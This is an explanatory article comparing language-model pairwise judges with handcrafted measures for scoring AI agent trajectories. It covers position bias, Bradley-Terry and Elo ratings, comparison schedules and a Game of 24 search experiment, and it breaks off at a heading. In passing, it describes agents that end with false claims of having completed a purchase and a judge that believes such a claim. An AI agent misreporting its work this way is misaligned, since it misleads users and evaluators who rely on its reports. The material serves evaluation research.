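# Language models as pairwise judges of agent trajectories, compared with handcrafted measures of success

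## Agents, trajectories and the ways of scoring them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking on a web page, editing a file or querying a database, and reading the result of each before taking the next. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, so developers often run it several times and need a way to tell which attempt went better. One way is a handcrafted measure, a score or pass/fail check that people write for the task. It might test whether the answer equals a given string or whether a particular row appears in a database. Another is a pairwise judge, a second language model that is shown two attempts and asked which is better. The two methods tend to make different mistakes.

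*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes a shopping task in which the user wanted an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. In this attempt, the cart run, the agent found the right product, a 10.4-ounce box of Cocoa Puffs, put it in the cart, told the user what it had found, and stopped without buying anything. In a hypothetical second attempt, the order run, the agent finds the same box through the search bar, places the order and ends with the message "Your order is complete". Any sensible measure should score the order run higher, but several common ones don't.

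### Trajectories and ground truth

The full record of one attempt is its trajectory. Lù and colleagues write it as a sequence:

T = (o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ)

The observation oᵢ is the state of the browser at step i, rᵢ is the agent's written reasoning at that step, and aᵢ is the action it took. Each observation contains a screenshot, the page's underlying structure as text, and a simpler text outline called the accessibility tree. In the cart run, the last action is the click that adds the cereal, and oₙ is the page that follows.

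A trajectory also contains whatever the agent says about its own work, which may be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

Ground truth is the outcome or label that a study treats as correct. Lù and colleagues had six experts review the screenshots, actions and reasoning of 1,302 trajectories and mark each as a success or a failure. A second annotator also labeled one batch, and the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time, so even careful human labels are open to dispute for about one trajectory in ten. Other studies use a program to determine the ground truth, which can also go wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude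 Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution.

### Families of handcrafted measure

Two papers together describe five families of measures. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) covers three ways to check an agent's final result: string matching, program testing, and comparison of the final state with a correct one. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also describes measures of the route the agent took and of how near it came to its goal.

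The simplest handcrafted measure is exact match, in which a program compares the agent's answer with a stored string. It takes little compute and returns the same verdict every time, but it can reject correct answers because of their wording. One task that Lù and colleagues discuss asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the name. A looser rule can also give wrong verdicts. If the shopping task passed any final message that contained the words "Cocoa Puffs", the cart run would pass even though it bought nothing, and the order run would fail.

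A second family compares the agent's actions with a reference sequence that a person recorded. This shows where an attempt left the reference path, and researchers can break the result down by type of action. It also works on stored screenshots, without a live website. But most tasks have more than one correct path. *ALRM* (2026), a study of robots directed by language models, gives the example of a robot told to move all the objects into a basket. The robot can take them in any order, but only one sequence matches the reference. Similarly, if the reference shopper used the category menu, the comparison marks the order run wrong at its first click. Tang and colleagues describe two less strict versions. One lets the agent take extra steps, as long as the reference steps all occur in the right order. The other checks only critical nodes, the actions or states that every valid route must include.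 Placing the order is such a node, and a check for it would separate the two shopping runs correctly.

Distance to the goal gives a graded score. In WebVLN, a web-navigation benchmark in Tang and colleagues' survey, the score is the length of the shortest path of links from the page where the agent stopped to the target page. Such a measure can rank attempts even when all of them failed, which pass/fail checks can't do. But a failed attempt can also score very well, as the cart run would, because it stopped perhaps two clicks short of a purchase.

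Partial credit has the same weakness. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scored each desktop task by the share of checks that passed, with about seven checks per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned 88.4% of the credit on average but completed only 68.3% of the tasks.

Final-state checks inspect the environment after the agent stops and ignore what the agent said. For the cereal, a script would check the shop's database for an order for that box, so the order run passes and the cart run fails. Wei and colleagues found that such hard-coded checks agreed with human verdicts more closely than a language-model judge did, especially where success depended on details that screenshots don't show. These checks take a lot of work to build because each task may need its own inspection code. Their typical fault, which *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out, is that they ignore how the agent reached the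 final state. If the order run had also bought three unwanted boxes of something else, a script that looked only for the Cocoa Puffs would still pass it.

Programming tasks are usually scored with a test suite. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, accepts a solution only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. Any implementation that behaves correctly can pass, however it is written. The typical fault is a test that checks for something the task didn't specify. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which found that a task could require a script without stating where to save it, while the tests checked only one location.

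### Pointwise and pairwise judges

All of these measures require someone to define success beforehand. A language-model judge can work from the request and the record alone. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) calls the two main forms of judge pointwise and pairwise.

A pointwise judge assesses one trajectory on its own. Under the typical prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judge receives the instruction and a single trajectory, and must look for errors, explain its reasoning and give a final verdict of true or false. Other pointwise judges return a number. A pairwise judge receives two trajectories for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie.

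Pairwise judging became established in the evaluation of chatbots, where *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) compared language models' choices with people's. Researchers then used model judges on agents, at first often scoring one trajectory at a time. Later, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., 2026) compared pairs of whole trajectories in coding, robotics and medicine.

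Parts of the prompt that Zheng and colleagues used recur in most later ones. They told the model to act as an impartial judge, listed what to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and warned it not to let the answers' order, their length or the assistants' names affect the verdict. The user's question and the two answers follow, with markers around each, and the model must reply in a fixed format, choosing A, B, or C for a tie. Kwok and colleagues kept this outline for agents but changed the reply. Their judge reads the task, the criteria and both trajectories, then gives each trajectory its own correctness score on a twenty-step scale. The scale runs from incorrect through borderline to correct, and the trajectory with the higher score wins.

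For the cereal task, such a prompt would contain the shopper's request, a criterion such as "every part of the request must be complete", and the two records. Comparing the records may expose a failure that is hard to see in one alone, because one trajectory ends with an order and the other with a full cart. The judge that Lù and colleagues examined was given only the trajectory that ended with a full cart, and it wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. A comparison might have prevented that mistake, though a judge that accepts the agent's claims without checking them could repeat it even with two trajectories.

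Judges also rarely get the complete record. One version of Lù and colleagues' judge received the final screenshot and another the final accessibility tree, alongside the agent's reasoning and actions. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses a model to decide whether two trajectories reached equivalent outcomes, but gives it truncated tool outputs. If the only line confirming a purchase is cut, changing the judge's prompt can't recover it.

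Pairwise judging has drawbacks of its own. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of attempts, so five attempts make 10 pairs and twenty make 190. A comparison is also only relative, so a judge can pick a winner from two failed attempts, and the verdict alone doesn't show that both failed. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores may miss small differences between answers, and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

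### Why judges see each pair twice

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a trajectory because it comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues give an example with two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 called the first answer more detailed, but when the researchers swapped the order, it called the other answer, now first, more detailed. Their standard prompt told the judge to avoid position biases, yet all three models they tested with it still showed a strong position bias.

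The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only when the judge picks the same trajectory both times. If the judge picks whichever trajectory comes first both times, the result is a tie. Researchers can instead assign the positions at random, which takes half as many judgements. The effect of order then evens out over many pairs, but it may still affect any single verdict. Kwok and colleagues arrange the attempts in a ring and compare neighbours, so that each attempt appears once in each position before the later rounds.

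*Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) used a judge to compare continuations of web text, showing it each pair in both orders. The judge called the two equal in only 0.3% of its replies, but 22.8% of the comparisons ended as ties because the two orders gave conflicting answers. Ties in such a study are mostly a sign that the judge is inconsistent. Swapping the order also doesn't correct errors unrelated to order, since a judge can mistake a full cart for a purchase both times.

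### What people do with a comparison

Comparisons serve four purposes. The first is to steer a search while the agent is still working. Kwok and colleagues built TurboAgent, a tool that sits between a coding agent and its model. For each request the agent makes, TurboAgent obtains several candidate responses, has the judge compare them, and passes the winner to the agent.

Developers can also wait until several attempts have finished and submit the one the judge ranks highest. The judge then affects which result the user receives, but not how the agent produced it.

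Comparisons can also supply a training signal. Kwok and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a method that scores each response relative to others for the same problem. Early in training, every response to a problem may be wrong, so checking the final answers gives them all the same score and the model has nothing to learn from. Comparing the quality of their reasoning gives them different scores.

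Finally, comparisons can rank whole systems. Zheng and colleagues averaged each chatbot's win rate against all the others. A common alternative is an Elo score, a rating that rises with each win and falls with each loss.

One wrong choice during a search can misdirect the rest of the run, but in a ranking built from thousands of comparisons, random errors largely cancel and only a consistent bias does harm.

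### Counting how well a judge does

To test a judge, researchers need pairs with a known right answer. A mixed pair is two trajectories for the same task, exactly one of which succeeded, like the cart run and the order run. If an agent tries a task five times and succeeds twice, the five attempts form 10 pairs, and 2 × 3 = 6 of them are mixed. In the other four pairs, both attempts succeeded or both failed, so success alone doesn't show which attempt was better.

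Pairwise accuracy is the share of mixed pairs in which the judge prefers the successful trajectory, with a tie counting as one half. A judge with 7 correct choices, 2 ties and 1 error in ten pairs scores (7 + 1) / 10 = 80%. Random guessing scores 50% on average, and so does a judge that always declares a tie.

A judge's measured accuracy depends partly on how ties are treated. Kwok and colleagues had a model compare one successful and one failed trajectory 100 times, on a task to make a slow database query run faster. When the judge gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, it ranked the successful trajectory higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times, which gives an accuracy of 56% if each tie counts as half correct. When the researchers instead averaged the scores on a twenty-step scale, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, there were no ties and accuracy rose to 77%. However,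 this method chose the failed trajectory 23 times, while the first never did.

Best-of-N selection means running N attempts at a task and submitting the one that a judge or measure ranks highest. Its success rate can't exceed the oracle ceiling, which is the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at each of ten shopping tasks. Half of all the attempts succeed, and eight of the tasks have at least one success. Picking at random gives 50% on average, the oracle ceiling is 80%, and a judge that picks a successful attempt on seven tasks reaches 70%.

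Real gains are often smaller. With five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues report a success rate of 83.1% for a single attempt, 86.5% after selection by their judge, and an oracle ceiling of 92.1%. The judge therefore gained 3.4 of the 9 possible percentage points. The gap between the single-attempt rate and the ceiling depends on the agent and on N, and a better judge cannot widen it. If an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half, there are no mixed pairs, so the ceiling equals the single-attempt rate and even a perfect judge cannot raise the success rate.

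## What the mathematics of pairwise comparison predicts

When an agent makes two attempts per task, the gain from letting a judge choose between them depends on how often exactly one attempt succeeds and how often the judge picks that one.

### The gain from choosing between two attempts

Suppose an agent tries every task twice. Let b be the share of tasks on which both attempts succeed, m the share with a mixed pair, and a the judge's pairwise accuracy. Submitting one attempt at random succeeds on b + m/2 of the tasks, because a coin toss finds the successful attempt in half of the mixed pairs. The judge finds it in a share a of them, so its choices succeed on b + ma. Subtracting one from the other leaves

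gain = m(a − ½)

If 40% of tasks have a mixed pair and the judge's accuracy is 75%, selection adds 0.40 × 0.25 = 10 percentage points. A perfect judge would add 20, and a judge with 45% accuracy would subtract 2.

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, a pair contains one success and one failure with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 50% when p = 0.5 but only 9.5% when p = 0.95. The same judge would add about 2.4 points in the second case, so a small gain on an easy benchmark doesn't show that the judge is poor.

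With more than two attempts, accuracy alone no longer determines the gain. Suppose an agent tries the cereal task five times and buys the box once, and one of the four failures ends with a false claim that the order went through. A judge that always believes the claim gets three of the four mixed pairs (the success against each failure) right, so its accuracy is 75%. But it prefers the attempt with the false claim to every other attempt, so it always submits that one. A judge with the same accuracy that misjudged a different failure each time would often pick the real purchase.

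### Ties and pass/fail checks

Take an exact-match rule that never accepts a wrong answer but, because of wording, accepts only 40% of the right ones. On a mixed pair it picks the success 40% of the time. In the other 60% it rejects both attempts, which is a tie. Its pairwise accuracy is

a = 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × ½ = 0.70

A rule that makes no errors but ties on a share t of mixed pairs has a = 1 − t/2. A judge that never ties but is wrong on a quarter of mixed pairs has a = 0.75, so it beats the rule when t is more than one half. With m = 0.40, for example, the judge adds 10 points, while a rule that ties on 60% of mixed pairs adds 8.

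That comparison assumes that somebody has to submit an attempt either way. If a person can look at the tied pairs, the rule may be the better tool, since all of its decisions are correct. Developers can also apply the rule first and send only the ties to the judge. The combined accuracy is then 0.40 + 0.60a′, where a′ is the judge's accuracy on the tied pairs. This is 0.85 if a′ is 0.75, and it is higher than the judge's accuracy on all pairs if a′ is above about 0.58. However, the pairs that the rule leaves tied may also be harder for the judge.

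Most pass/fail checks make errors in both directions. As *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out, unit tests can miss edge cases, and verifiers for mathematics often recognise only some of the valid responses. Let s be the share of successful attempts that a check passes and f the share of failed attempts that it passes. On a mixed pair there are three possibilities:

- The check passes only the success, with probability s(1 − f). This counts as 1.
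- It passes both or rejects both, with probability sf + (1 − s)(1 − f). This counts as ½.
- It passes only the failure, with probability (1 − s)f. This counts as 0.

Adding these up gives

a = s(1 − f) + ½[sf + (1 − s)(1 − f)] = ½ + (s − f)/2

The exact-match rule passes 40% of successes and no failures (s = 0.40, f = 0), so a is again 0.70. A test suite that passes 95% of successes and 35% of failures has a = 0.80. A check that passes everything has a = 0.50, even though it passes every success.

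Multiplying s by 1 − f assumes that the two verdicts are independent, meaning that the check is no more likely to reject the failure when it has rejected the success. This is often false. For example, a test that looks for a script in one undocumented place may well reject both attempts. The formula for a still holds, because if S and F equal 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, every mixed pair counts as ½ + (S − F)/2, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated. Dependence changes only how much of the shortfall comes from ties and how much from errors. It matters more that s and f are rates for the attempts in mixed pairs. Rates taken over a whole benchmark also include tasks that the agent always solves or never solves, where the check may behave differently.

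Pairwise accuracy is closely related to AUROC, a standard score for classifiers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Pairwise accuracy is the same quantity when both examples come from the same task. A measure that gives every attempt at an easy task the same high score, and every attempt at a hard task the same low score, could have a high AUROC over all attempts. But it would tie whenever it compared a success and a failure at the same task, so it couldn't help select the better attempt.

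### Turning verdicts into ratings

Ranking many attempts or systems means combining verdicts that may conflict. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item i a strength θᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

An item's chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength between the two items. Equal items each win half the time, an item that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time, and an item that is stronger by 3 wins 95% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

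Under this model, odds multiply. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C equally often, each has odds of 3 to 1, so A's odds against C are 9 to 1 and A should win 90% of the time. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked such predictions on chatbot answers, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. Multiplying these odds predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's answers would beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, and they won 72%.

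Kwok and colleagues use their judge's scores directly as the strengths in the formula. They first rescale each score to lie between 0 and 1, so two strengths never differ by more than 1. The best possible score against the worst therefore counts as 0.73 of a win, and a narrow preference counts as barely more than half. Adding up these fractions gives an attempt credit for winning clearly as well as for winning often.

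An Elo score uses the same curve but changes after each comparison. Ye, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Decision-Making Agent with Learning Internal Utility Judgment*, used it to rate an agent's attempts while the agent was still searching for a solution. If attempts x and y have scores vₓ and v_y, the expected result for x is

E = 1 / (1 + e^(−(vₓ − v_y)/r))

and after the comparison the program sets

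new vₓ = vₓ + K(R − E)

R is 1 if x wins in both presentation orders, 0 if y does, and ½ otherwise. y's score changes by the same amount as x's, in the opposite direction. Ye and colleagues gave every attempt a starting score of 0 and set K = 50 and r = 173.72. This r is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, as in chess.

For example, the order run, which bought the cereal, and the cart run, which didn't, both start at 0, so E = 0.5. The judge picks the order run, which gains 50 × (1 − 0.5) = 25 points, while the cart run falls to −25. In a second comparison, the judge wrongly picks the cart run. The order run's 50-point lead gave it an expected result of 1/(1 + e^(−50/173.72)) = 0.571, so it loses 50 × 0.571 = 28.6 points and drops to −3.6, while the cart run rises to 3.6. Each has won once, so a Bradley-Terry fit would rate them equal,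 but under Elo the cart run leads because its win came last.

A smaller K reduces this effect but needs more comparisons to separate good attempts from bad. Ye and colleagues tried three values on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the solver must make 24 from four numbers. The agent solved 34% of puzzles with K = 10, 48% with K = 50 and 43% with K = 100. But their main results give 43% for K = 50, so the difference between 50 and 100 probably means little.

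### Which errors distort a ranking

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge's errors do more damage when the two items differ more in strength. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) shows that reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood, the quantity that the fit maximises, by exactly the difference in strength between the two items. A reversal between near-equals barely changes the log-likelihood, because the model gives both results similar probabilities. Reversing a verdict between a strong item and a weak one wrongly lowers the strong item's rating and raises the weak one's.

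In a simulation, all judges agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs but differed in where they disagreed. Their rankings were worse when more of the disagreements fell on pairs of very unequal quality. Six language models then judged pairs drawn from 200 school reading texts and 200 student essays that people had already rated. A judge's consistency on the most unequal pairs, when the order was swapped, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of its final ranking. For the closest pairs the correlation was 0.25, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of 12. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, kept its verdict after the swap on only 22% of the reading-text pairs, yet its ranking matched the human one about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%.

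This helps when ranking systems over thousands of comparisons, but applies poorly to choosing a single attempt. Two trajectories can read almost identically while one of them fails a hidden test, and choosing the wrong one means failing the whole task. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more as tasks get harder and leading systems perform more similarly.

### Which errors damage training

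Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, worked out how judge errors affect training when comparisons are the agent's only feedback. Several trajectories start from the same state. At chosen moments, the judge compares each pair still running and gives a label of +1, 0 or −1 for which did better from that point on. A trajectory's average label becomes the credit for the action it took at that moment, and training makes actions with positive credit more likely.

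Suppose first that the judge reverses each label with probability ε, however different the two outcomes are. A label that should be +1 then averages 1 − 2ε, so the signal is half its proper size at ε = 0.25 and zero at ε = 0.5. Below ε = 0.5, the average update still points in the right direction, but the individual labels vary as much as before, so noise makes up more of every update. Because Yu's method divides the credits by their spread, a weaker signal doesn't simply produce smaller, safer steps.

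Errors near ties are less harmful. A judge might reverse 40% of labels when two outcomes are almost equal and 2% when they are far apart. Close comparisons then keep 0.2 of their weight and clear ones keep 0.96. Yu proves that if errors do not become more frequent as the gap grows, a better outcome never receives less average credit than a worse one. The paper's abstract describes the expected update as unchanged, which is a little too strong, because close comparisons do lose weight and the proof shows only that the order in which training favours the actions is preserved.

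Position bias also leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged, provided that the order of presentation is independent of the agent's actions. If the judge picks whichever trajectory comes first on a share β of pairs, those verdicts add and remove credit at random, which makes the updates noisier. They also replace informative verdicts, so the signal shrinks to 1 − β of its size. If a program always showed the shorter trajectory first, the order would depend on the actions, and the same bias would teach the agent to stop early.

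Yu's training runs broadly fit these predictions, with independent flips doing far more harm than the other kinds of error at a similar overall rate. But the result about near-ties helps only if enough comparisons are clear. An untrained agent may fail in much the same way every time, which would make nearly all comparisons between its trajectories near-ties.

### When the more frequent winner is worse

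Even a judge that makes no errors can push training towards a worse option, because a comparison records which option won but not by how much. In Yu's example, one action always earns 0. Another earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, so its average is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. The second action wins 90% of the comparisons and loses 10%, a net score of 0.8, so training on comparisons moves towards it. Yu ran a similar choice among five actions 20 times, and all 20 runs ended on the action that won often but had the lower average.

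Numerical rewards don't automatically solve this. GRPO, a common training method, rescales the rewards within each group of attempts by their spread, and it also led to the worse action in all 20 runs. Only the version that used the rewards without this rescaling avoided the worse action.

The same problem affects rankings of systems. A system that usually does slightly better than its rival but deletes the user's files one time in ten would win 90% of comparisons, which puts it about 380 points ahead on the chess scale. Using the judge to choose among finished attempts is safer, because it can reject an attempt that deleted the files.

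The problem does not arise when every outcome is simply a success or a failure. If two systems succeed independently with probabilities p and q, the first wins a share p(1 − q) of comparisons and loses a share q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, the gap between their success rates. Comparisons mislead in this way only when some successes or failures are much better or worse than others.

### Preference cycles

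Bradley-Terry strengths always put trajectories in a single order, but a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single order fits. This can happen when the judge weighs several criteria. Suppose the ranking from best to worst is A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on speed; and C, A, B on tidiness. If the judge picks whichever trajectory is better on two of the three criteria, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

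Cycles are easy to count. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula for n items in which every pair has a winner and item i has wᵢ wins:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

The first term is the number of possible triples. The sum counts the triples without a cycle, because each of those has exactly one item that beats the other two. Suppose five attempts have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. There are 10 triples, and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, so two triples are cyclic. Five attempts can have at most five cyclic triples. The coefficient of consistency is one minus the ratio of the actual number to this maximum, or 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The cycles here don't affect which attempt is selected, since one attempt beat all the others.

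A few cycles don't prove that a judge's preferences are incoherent. A judge that chose by coin toss would make a quarter of all triples cyclic on average. Even a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly will produce some cycles. If it prefers A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% of the time, and A to C 90% of the time, comparing each pair once will produce a cycle about 11% of the time.

The absence of cycles doesn't show much about a judge's quality either. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that shuffles the candidates and answers every comparison according to the shuffled order. It never produces a cycle, but its ranking is random. They recommend also checking whether repeated runs give similar rankings. When they had three models prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, Llama always had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable. A judge that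 always prefers the longer trajectory would pass both checks.

Xu and colleagues measured cycles on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chatbots, using four groups of three systems. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences didn't fit any order on between 4% and 8.5% of instructions, and the rate was highest when all three systems were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates were 21% to 23% in every group, close to the rate for coin tosses. The order of presentation affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of instructions.

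Position bias explains much of this, but not all. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the order didn't change its verdicts. Judging each pair in both orders cut its cycles by 17% to 44% compared with assigning positions at random. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

Averaging over all instructions removed the outright cycles between systems, but smaller inconsistencies remained. These can change the rankings on a leaderboard that compares every system with one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 systems using each in turn as the opponent, and only 20% of the systems kept the same place in all 20 rankings.

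Results for later judges vary, partly because studies count different things. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Brocai and Becker found no true cycles in any of their 12 tests. In 4% to 29% of triples, however, the judge tied A with B and B with C but not A with C. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts this pattern as an inconsistency, but it can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

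*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only the triples in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, and at most 1.7% of those were cyclic. That filter removes many of the close comparisons, where cycles are most likely. All these figures come from judgements of ordinary text, so the rate for long agent trajectories could differ.

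### How many comparisons to buy

A round robin compares every attempt with every other, and several schedules need far fewer comparisons.

| Schedule | Comparisons | For N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 190 |
| Pivot tournament with k pivots | N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 | 57 for k = 2 |
| Swiss schedule | a fixed budget, such as N, 2N or 3N | 20, 40 or 60 |
| Knockout, each match judged K times | K(N − 1) | 19 for K = 1 |

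The pivot tournament, the method of Kwok and colleagues, begins with the ring of neighbours, which takes 20 comparisons. The two attempts with the best results become pivots. Each of the other 18 is then compared with both pivots, adding 36 comparisons, and the pivots are compared with each other once, for a total of 57. The program skips pairs already compared in the ring, so the actual count is 53 or 54. Because pivots are in many more comparisons than the rest, the winner is the attempt with the best average result per comparison. A successful attempt that does badly in the ring can still recover by beating both pivots. The saving over comparing every pair shrinks as the number of pivots, k, grows. With nine pivots, the formula gives 155 comparisons.

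*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a Swiss schedule, named after the chess format in which players meet opponents with similar results. The schedule first gives every attempt a minimum number of comparisons. It then sorts the attempts by their current scores and uses the remaining comparisons on neighbours that haven't yet been compared with each other. The judge rates both attempts from 1 to 10, and the gap between the ratings sets the weight of the result, so a 9 against a 3 counts six times as much as a 6 against a 5.

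Pairing neighbours makes sense under the Bradley-Terry model because a verdict is most informative when two attempts are evenly matched and adds little when one is almost certain to win. This is compatible with Brocai and Becker's finding that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking, since a verdict can be worth knowing even if getting it wrong does little damage. But the argument assumes that the verdict on a close pair reflects quality. Xu and colleagues found position bias and cycles concentrated among systems of similar quality, at least for the stronger judge, so a Swiss schedule may make most of its comparisons where the judge is least reliable.

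A knockout needs the fewest comparisons of any schedule, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate a successful attempt. If only one of 16 attempts succeeded, it has to win four matches in a row. With a judge that is right 75% of the time, it does so with probability 0.75⁴, or 32%, compared with a 6% chance of choosing it at random. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) judges each match several times to reduce this risk. If errors were independent, the majority of three verdicts would be right 84% of the time, and the successful attempt would win 51% of tournaments.

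Errors usually aren't independent. When Kwok and colleagues averaged 16 evaluations of each pair, accuracy rose only from 74.7% to 77.5%. A majority of 15 independent verdicts, each with a 74.7% chance of being right, would be right about 98% of the time.

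## Experiments that replace a rule with a judge during search

During a search, a bad measure can keep the agent from ever finding a solution, because its results affect which attempts the agent makes next. Ye and colleagues tested this by running the same search method with either a language model or a handcrafted rule to compare attempts. The test is fairly old. Most of the experiments use GPT-3.5, and the first version was posted in August 2023, though the work was published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

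### How RaDAgent searches

The RaDAgent system alternates between making a new attempt and comparing it with earlier ones. It stores the attempts as a tree, in which each branch is a step the agent took and each path from root to tip is one trajectory. Attempts that begin with the same steps share those branches.

To start a new attempt, the program walks down the tree from the root. At each point it picks either a step already tried there or an extra option, "try something new", which has a score of 0. The chance of picking an option is proportional to e^(v/T), where v is the option's Elo score and T is a temperature that sets how strongly the search favours high scores. If two known steps have scores of 25 and −25 and T is 50, the program follows the better step about half the time and the weaker one 19% of the time, and tries something new 31% of the time. Once the program picks "try something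 new", the agent works from that point to the end of the task. No trajectory may exceed 12 steps.

The program then picks an earlier attempt at random and asks the model whether that attempt or the new one is "better and closer to solving the task". The prompt contains the task description, the user's request and both trajectories. The program presents the pair in both orders, and the model must choose one trajectory each time, so a comparison is a draw only when the two choices conflict. In the main experiments, each new attempt went through two such comparisons.

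Each result changes the Elo scores of the last steps of the two attempts. Earlier steps then get their scores from the steps that followed them, as an average weighted by the same e^(v/T). If a step led to two others with scores of 25 and −25, its own score is 11.6 at T = 50 and 24.7 at T = 10. At a low temperature, in other words, a step counts as nearly as good as the best thing it led to. The temperature falls as comparisons accumulate:

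T = T₀ / (1 + √ln(M + 1))

Here T₀ is the starting temperature and M is the number of times the step's score has changed. One update lowers T to 55% of T₀, and ten lower it to 39%. The search therefore explores widely at first and later concentrates on steps whose scores are based on more evidence. After 20 attempts, the program submits the attempt whose last step has the highest Elo score.

This kind of search works only if the program can return to an earlier point in the task. An agent shopping for cereal can go back to the search page and try another product, but only until it places the order. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with irreversible steps would need some way to roll actions back.

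### The Game of 24 test

The replacement test used 100 puzzles from Game of 24, in which the player must use each of four given numbers exactly once and may add, subtract, multiply and divide. Each step replaces two numbers with one result, so a complete attempt has three steps. GPT-3.5 was both the agent and the judge.

For the handcrafted version, Ye and colleagues replaced the model's comparisons with a rule that the attempt whose final result is closer to 24 wins, and two attempts equally close to 24 tie. They also ran several other methods on the same game.

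| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| RaDAgent with the model's comparisons | 43% |
| RaDAgent with a simpler judging prompt | 36% |
| RaDAgent with the closest-to-24 rule | 26% |
| DFSDT | 29% |
| Tree search with a model's rating of each step, 100 simulations per step | 40% |
| The same tree search, 40 simulations per step | 22% |
| One attempt, no search | 6% |

DFSDT is a depth-first search in which the model decides whether to continue along a path or abandon it and expand another. It was the best baseline in the main results, and it did slightly better than the rule.

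Ye and colleagues explain that a result can be numerically close to 24 without being close in terms of the operations needed. The sum of 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 22, which is only 2 away, but the only solution with those numbers is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), so any attempt that begins with addition has already failed. Another attempt might divide 8 by 3, subtract the result from 3 to get 1/3, and then multiply the remaining 8 by 1/3 instead of dividing. It ends at about 2.67, more than 21 away, although changing that one operation would give 24.

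The rule ranks the attempt that began with addition higher, so that addition gains Elo points and later attempts start from it more often, even though it cannot lead to a solution. A judge that understood the puzzle would favour the attempt that began with 8 ÷ 3.

The rule probably harms exploration more than it harms the final choice. An attempt that reaches 24 has a distance of zero, so under this rule it can tie with another correct attempt but never lose. Most of the 17-point deficit would then come from puzzles where the search never reached 24.

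That inference has a gap, because the program submits the attempt with the most Elo points, and points depend on the number of comparisons as well as their results. A solution found on the last attempt is compared only twice. If it wins both comparisons against opponents with no points, it finishes with about 48. A near miss from early in the search can be compared with several later attempts, and six wins against similar opponents would give it about 126, so the program would submit the near miss. Ye and colleagues don't report how often a search found 24 but submitted something else, a figure that would settle the question. Checking for an exact 24 before the final choice would prevent this error, whichever measure guided the search.

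### How far to trust the result

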